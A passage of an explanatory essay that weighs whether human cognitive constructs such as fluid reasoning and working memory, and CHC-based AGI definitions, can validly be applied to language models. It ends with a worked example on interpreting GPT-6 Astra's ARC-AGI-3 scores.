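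A subject left out of this later training may still have appeared in the model's original training text. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The puzzle training contained no mathematics, but the original training text probably did. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that models were more accurate on numerical problems whose terms occurred more often in the models' original training text. Puzzle training may therefore help most on tests whose material the model has already seen. Testing on newly written problems would reduce the overlap between the tests and the original training text.

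### Abilities during training

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during its training. Testing these copies gives the nearest equivalent to a person's test scores from childhood. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from ten models in four families to record when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks.

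The abilities appeared in a fairly stable order across models. Models learned to copy text early, then to change words' case and grammatical form, then to translate words, and they learned to solve multi-step problems late. Across pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64.

Some tasks combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Of 76 combined tasks, 54 appeared no earlier than either of their parts. The order would be much the same whether or not learning the parts helped the model learn the combination. If a model succeeds at each part 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will succeed at both only 72% of the time, below the 80% threshold.

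The stable order may also reflect how difficult or common the tasks are. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes theories in which models learn skills in order of their frequency in the training text. Agreement between the models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's best score. They attribute the drop to weak models that reach a low best score early without mastering the task.

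Two abilities can rise together without either supporting the other. Suppose a model's arithmetic scores at four checkpoints are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and its vocabulary scores are 30, 45, 60 and 75. Their correlation is 1, but continued training could have raised each separately. Mutualism also predicts that abilities become more strongly correlated across models during training. Testing that would take many independent training runs, compared at the same stages.

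A stronger test would change the training data. A researcher could train two copies of the same checkpoint on equal amounts of text, but exclude arithmetic from one copy's data. If reasoning then improved more slowly in that copy, it would mean that arithmetic text contributes to reasoning.

### Adding code to the training text

Researchers have run experiments of roughly this kind with computer code. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with two models trained only on text, one the same size and one five times as large. The model trained on code did better than each of them on most reasoning tasks, although most of the tasks didn't involve code.

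Later findings conflict. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites an observational study in which code did not improve performance on tasks inspired by cognitive psychology. It also criticises an experiment that removed code without controlling for the amount of data. A model trained this way gets less training overall, so its lower scores might not be due to the missing code. Replacing the code with more text keeps the total constant, but any difference in scores could then come from the extra text.

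The effects also vary between tests with similar labels. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) varied the share of code from 25% to 45%. In models with one billion parameters, a higher share of code was associated with lower scores on MNLI (a correlation of −0.68) and slightly higher scores on RTE (0.25), although both test whether one statement follows from another. If these correlations are based on only the three shares of code tested, a correlation at least as strong as −0.68 would arise by chance about half the time.

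It is also unclear which property of code might help. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) investigates this by fine-tuning models on matching sets of instructions in ordinary language and in code, and on altered versions of that code, for instance with the comments shuffled. A similar experiment could test whether training working memory improves reasoning. One copy of a model could train on scorekeeping problems with 50 updates, and another on the same kinds of problems with one update, with equal amounts of text and the same answer format. If the first copy then did better than the second on new matrix puzzles made of letters, practice at keeping track would have improved its reasoning.

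## Deciding whether to reuse, adapt or abandon the human construct

Nobody has yet shown that fluid reasoning and working memory are related in models as they are in people. Researchers who test models still have to name their scores and say what follows from them. They can reuse the human constructs, adapt them to models, or abandon them and develop new ones.

### Reusing the human list of abilities

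CHC theory is the starting point for a prominent definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth ("versatility") and level ("proficiency") of its mental abilities. The paper divides those abilities into ten domains, adapted from the broad abilities of CHC theory, each worth ten points out of 100.

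Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, their version of fluid reasoning, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback in a card-sorting task. Their definition specifies types of task rather than a fixed set of items, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

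| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Much stronger models have since appeared, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models.

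CHC theory is a good starting point because nobody designed it to evaluate AI. Developers who choose their own list of abilities can favour what their models already do well. An outside list can also expose gaps. A leaderboard of exam questions would not have revealed that GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from one session to the next.

The independence is limited because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests, weights and pass mark with AI in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, separates these choices from the origin of CHC theory. Counting theory of mind as reasoning is one such choice, because theory of mind has no settled place in CHC theory. The audit also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

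A more basic objection is that psychologists arrived at the list through factor analysis, which finds only abilities on which people differ and so misses anything that nearly all healthy adults do equally well. Models may lack some of these shared abilities. For example, they often state invented facts with confidence, whereas in people this kind of confabulation occurs mainly in a few neurological conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues did give four points for avoiding hallucinations, but a list based only on differences between people could easily have left this ability out.

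Supporters of reuse can reply that the list is open to additions and that human psychology has other sources besides factor analysis. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They name ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions
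- two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

This framework is more cautious about human mechanisms, specifying what a system should be able to do but not how. It doesn't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to AI. It also doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give speed a tenth of the total.

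Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Their published profiles are hypothetical, so the framework has not yet produced scores to compare with those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Whether a checklist needs the correlations

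Adding up points for different abilities doesn't require those abilities to correlate. Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective from formative measurement models. In a reflective model, the construct produces the scores, so scores on different tests of it should correlate. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct, as with socioeconomic status. The AGI score is best understood as formative, so a language model could earn ten points for mathematics and none for memory, and the sum would still be a correct count of what it can do.

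However, a formative score depends heavily on its weights. If speed didn't count and the other nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5's total would be 60%. Training on large amounts of text helps with knowledge, reading and mathematics, and if those three counted as one domain instead, the total would be about 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weightings could be reasonable.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let strengths make up for disabling weaknesses. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage gets nine points for its speed, though it may be wrong to call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst part, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. But their total is a sum, so the weakest domain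 doesn't limit it. If it did, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score zero.

The correlations start to matter when someone draws conclusions about tasks that aren't on the checklist. A person who could do everything on it could almost certainly do many other mental tasks, but inferring the same about a model requires evidence from models. The word "versatility" in the definition suggests this wider conclusion, which a checklist alone can't support.

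The same problem arises within a domain. One card-sorting task can represent adaptation only if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that require adaptation. The problem also arises when researchers combine domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten domains to two dimensions, with on-the-spot reasoning corresponding to fluid reasoning and general knowledge to crystallised knowledge. Two scores summarise the ten domains well only if scores on the domains within each dimension are positively correlated across models.

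### Adapting constructs with data from models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, would keep the methods of psychology without assuming its findings. Their reason is that people give chatbots tasks no developer foresaw, such as writing a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, and nobody can test every task in advance. If a few constructs explain performance on many tasks, measuring those constructs could predict performance on new ones.

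Their procedure has three stages:

1. Identify the constructs. Experts can propose them from theory and observation, or researchers can look for them in models' scores with factor analysis.
2. Write items that depend on the intended construct and as little as possible on anything else.
3. Check that the scores are consistent and that they predict something outside the test, such as users' satisfaction.

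At the first stage, a construct's content can change while its name stays the same. Wang and colleagues propose defining emotional intelligence in AI as recognising, understanding and responding to people's emotions, leaving out awareness of one's own emotions. A sign of an ability in people may also fail to indicate that ability in models. For example, quick thinking is associated with high ability in people, but small models usually answer faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

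For the second stage, they recommend item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Suppose an older model solves half of a set of items with difficulty 1, and a newer model solves half of a different set with difficulty 2. Their percentages are equal, but the newer model is one unit more able. Researchers could therefore replace leaked items and still compare models across years. This works only if the two sets share items or some models have taken both, and if the items keep the same relative difficulty for every model.

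The approach assumes that a small number of constructs can explain what models do. Wang and colleagues take this assumption from behavioural science and cite the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote that "to deny this faith is to affirm the primary chaos of nature". For models, researchers can test the assumption rather than take it on faith, by measuring how well a few constructs predict held-back scores.

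Wang and colleagues are sometimes too optimistic about the result. They say we could confidently predict how a system that excels at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving would perform as a medical assistant, without testing it on specific tasks. That would be safe only after tests of many other systems had shown that those constructs predict medical performance, which the third stage is supposed to establish.

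The hardest problem for adaptation is deciding which models to use when re-estimating the correlations between abilities. The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign with the choice of models, and next year's models may be trained differently. Wang and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned model is still the same "person". They suggest treating a model under different settings as one person if its scores vary little and as a population if they vary a lot, perhaps using human variation as the standard. But scores may vary a lot because the model is sensitive to wording, which would be measurement error rather than a sign of many different test-takers.

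Relations between abilities are still useful when they change, as long as researchers keep checking them. Psychologists already have to update intelligence test norms as average scores rise. Researchers can use a relation estimated from this year's models to make a definite prediction about the next release, then test it within days. If the prediction fails, they can stop relying on the relation.

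### Developing tests for AI instead

Sühr and colleagues say that giving a language model a test designed for humans is like strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They argue that a model's score on an intelligence or personality test can be just as misleading, for two reasons.

One problem is a mismatch of populations. Test developers choose items and scoring rules by studying the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The factor loadings may not hold in another group, so the score may no longer have its intended meaning. This can happen even between groups of humans. For example, the SAT, a US college admission test, is unsuitable for assessing young children.

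The constructs can also be mismatched. Even if the test's loadings were the same for models as for humans, the theory behind it describes beings with bodies and social lives. Anxiety may be meaningless for a model, and models may differ from one another in ways that have no human counterpart. Sühr and colleagues recommend that researchers identify these differences and build tests around them.

Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, adds that the outcome a human test was designed to predict often doesn't exist for a model. SAT scores, for example, predict success at college, but models don't attend college. Test designers also make assumptions about the people taking their tests. They may allow for poor reading in a test of critical thinking but assume that everyone can count and knows the points of the compass. A model reads fluently but may lack such basic skills.

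The comparison with a heart-rate monitor fits personality tests better than ability tests. A robot arm has no pulse to measure, but a model that solves a reasoning problem has solved it, and the only doubt is whether it would do well at other kinds of reasoning. A human test can therefore be a useful set of problems even when its norms and usual interpretation don't apply.

Tests designed for AI also face the population problem. Sühr and colleagues say that most of measurement theory requires a defined population, and the unsolved problems they list include what a representative sample of models would be and how to cope with rapid change. New constructs are also slow to establish. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed as a separate system in 1974. It took decades of experiments to show that it was connected with short-term memory but distinct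 from it, and most models would be obsolete before a study of that length ended.

They answer that experiments on models can go much faster. Researchers can restart the same model as often as they like, reorder the answer options, change its training data, alter its parameters, or give it a far longer test than any person would tolerate. This is an advantage, but it helps more with finding out what causes a score than with assembling enough unrelated models.

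Sühr and colleagues are also less opposed to human constructs than their title suggests. They expect some constructs for AI to overlap with human ones, and they would accept a claim about "machine intelligence" if it fitted the network of relations established for people, which is close to Freiesleben's condition. One of Sühr's co-authors, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.

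### The objection from narrow cultural samples

The human pattern that models are compared with may come from only a small part of humanity. *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, makes this argument about tests of how models represent concepts. The human data usually come from narrow, mostly Western groups, although culture affects both how people think and what they think about. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect models to match one group, because they learn from text in many languages. It also attributes contradictory findings to the benchmarks and to models' sensitivity to prompts.

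For abilities, the objection applies most clearly to the content of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues include the name of the US president and the aims of the American civil rights movement among their examples of general knowledge, and they award three points for English usage. They acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. A well-educated adult in Indonesia could lose points on such a list without lacking any general ability.

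The objection is weaker against the positive manifold, which researchers have also found in samples outside the West, but the finer pattern of loadings could still differ between cultures. Researchers who compare models with people should therefore use human samples from several countries. If a model's loadings differ from Americans' loadings no more than Ecuadorians' do, the difference is poor evidence that models are unlike people in general.

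### Abandoning a test, a relation or a word

A human construct includes tests, a theory about how abilities are related, and a word that people already understand, and different evidence counts against each. Much of the disagreement about whether to keep or discard the construct comes from treating the three as one.

| What to abandon | When | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| A test | It is too easy for models, they have seen the answers, or their scores depend on something else | The word and the expected relations, for use with better tests |
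| A relation | Several good tests of each ability, given to enough unrelated models, don't show it | The tests, and the words as names for two separate abilities |
| A word | People keep drawing false conclusions from it, even with a qualification | The test, under a name that describes the task |

Researchers should abandon the test of repeating digits forwards, because even small models can repeat 50 of them. This is not evidence against working memory as a construct. If good tests showed that working memory and reasoning were unrelated in models, researchers would have to abandon the claim that they are related, but could still measure both. They might keep the term "working memory" in technical papers, where they can define it, and write "keeping track of changing information" for general readers.

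Separating the words, the tests and the relations also shows that the positions are partly compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues keep most of the words and adapt the tests, but don't estimate the relations. Wang and colleagues are willing to change all three when the data require it. Sühr and colleagues reject human tests as measures of human traits in models and want evidence for the relations before anyone uses the words. A researcher could accept Hendrycks and colleagues' list as a set of goals, estimate relations as Wang and colleagues propose, and still follow Sühr and colleagues in refusing to call the total score a measure of intelligence.

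### What to require for three uses of a score

**Ranking models requires the least groundwork.** A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions can test each candidate on similar questions, without a theory of intelligence or any human data. It should give every model the same instructions and tools, repeat the test with new questions, and trust only the differences that recur.

Sühr and colleagues discuss evidence that rankings can be more stable than scores. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the programs' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. However, this stability depends on the programs being trained on the same data, and most competing language models are trained on different data. If the company wants to rank models by a construct such as reasoning, it should also check that a second reasoning test, in a different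 format, gives a similar order.

**Predicting an untested ability requires a correlation from models.** Often it is better to avoid the prediction and test the ability directly, since another test may take a few hours for a model. When direct testing is impractical, the researcher should:

1. Find models similar to the new one that have taken good tests of both abilities, and count related models as a family.
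2. Check on held-back models that the known score improves the prediction beyond what compute and release date already provide.
3. Report how far off the prediction may be. With a correlation of *r*, the typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of the ability being predicted.

The last step matters because even strong correlations leave large prediction errors. When two scores correlate at 0.72, predicting one from the other gives a typical error 69% as large as guessing the average every time. At a correlation of 0.35, the error is 94% as large.

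Public claims about what a model can do require the most care, because readers will assume that abilities related in people are related in the same way in the model. A safe claim states the task, the conditions and any important ability that the test left out. Saying that a model is better than most people requires results from a suitable human sample on the same items under the same conditions. If the claim is about an ability and not just the test, it also requires evidence that the items measure that ability in the same way in people and models. A human word such as "reasoning" should be used without qualification only if the relations that readers will assume have also been found in models.

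Summaries of the AGI score quickly lose its details. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd tells general readers that 100% represents the human level and that GPT-5 scored 57%. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) has a subtitle saying that the framework "suggests we're already halfway to AGI", even though Khoja co-authored the definition. But the points don't measure how hard the remaining abilities are to build, so they don't show how far away AGI is. It would be more accurate to say that GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points on a list of mental tasks, with none for retaining new information.

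### From a high reasoning score to good working memory

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that test-takers have to learn to solve by trying things out. The puzzles are a reasonable, though not pure, test of fluid reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes on its actions. The score reflects both whether a model completes the puzzles and how few actions it needs. With another harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9%. Does either result show that Astra has a good working memory?

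Researchers can rank models without answering that question. They can compare results from the standard harness to rank models on these puzzles, but they should use memory tests to rank them on working memory.

The correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning was measured in people, so it doesn't justify predicting a model's score on one from its score on the other. The available model data are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. The AGI scores don't narrow that range, because they cover only two models, too few to establish a correlation even with ideal tests. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning and four for working memory are also weak evidence of a break with the human pattern, because eight of the ten memory points involve sounds, images or both. GPT-5 got full marks for the two points that involve only text, and so did GPT-4, which scored zero for reasoning.

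The gap between Astra's two scores is another reason for caution. The second harness managed context, which means it controlled what earlier information the model had in front of it, so it probably helped the model keep track. The gap therefore suggests that keeping track matters for these puzzles, although the two harnesses may differ in other ways. The 99.9% score is also weak evidence about the model's memory without that help.

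Suppose a later study of several dozen unrelated models found a correlation of 0.72 between reasoning and working memory. A model two standard deviations above average in reasoning would then be predicted to have a working memory 1.44 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 2.8. If the correlation were only 0.35, as one might expect between two single tests, the prediction would be 0.7, with a range from −1.1 to 2.5. Even if the human correlation carried over fully, then, a model that reasons well could have an almost average working memory. The best new models may also lie outside the range of those studied.

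A user deciding whether to trust Astra with a long, changing list of appointments should test it on such lists, with the tools it will have in actual use. A public statement could say that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on a test of how efficiently it solves unfamiliar puzzles, and that this result doesn't show how well it keeps track of changing information.
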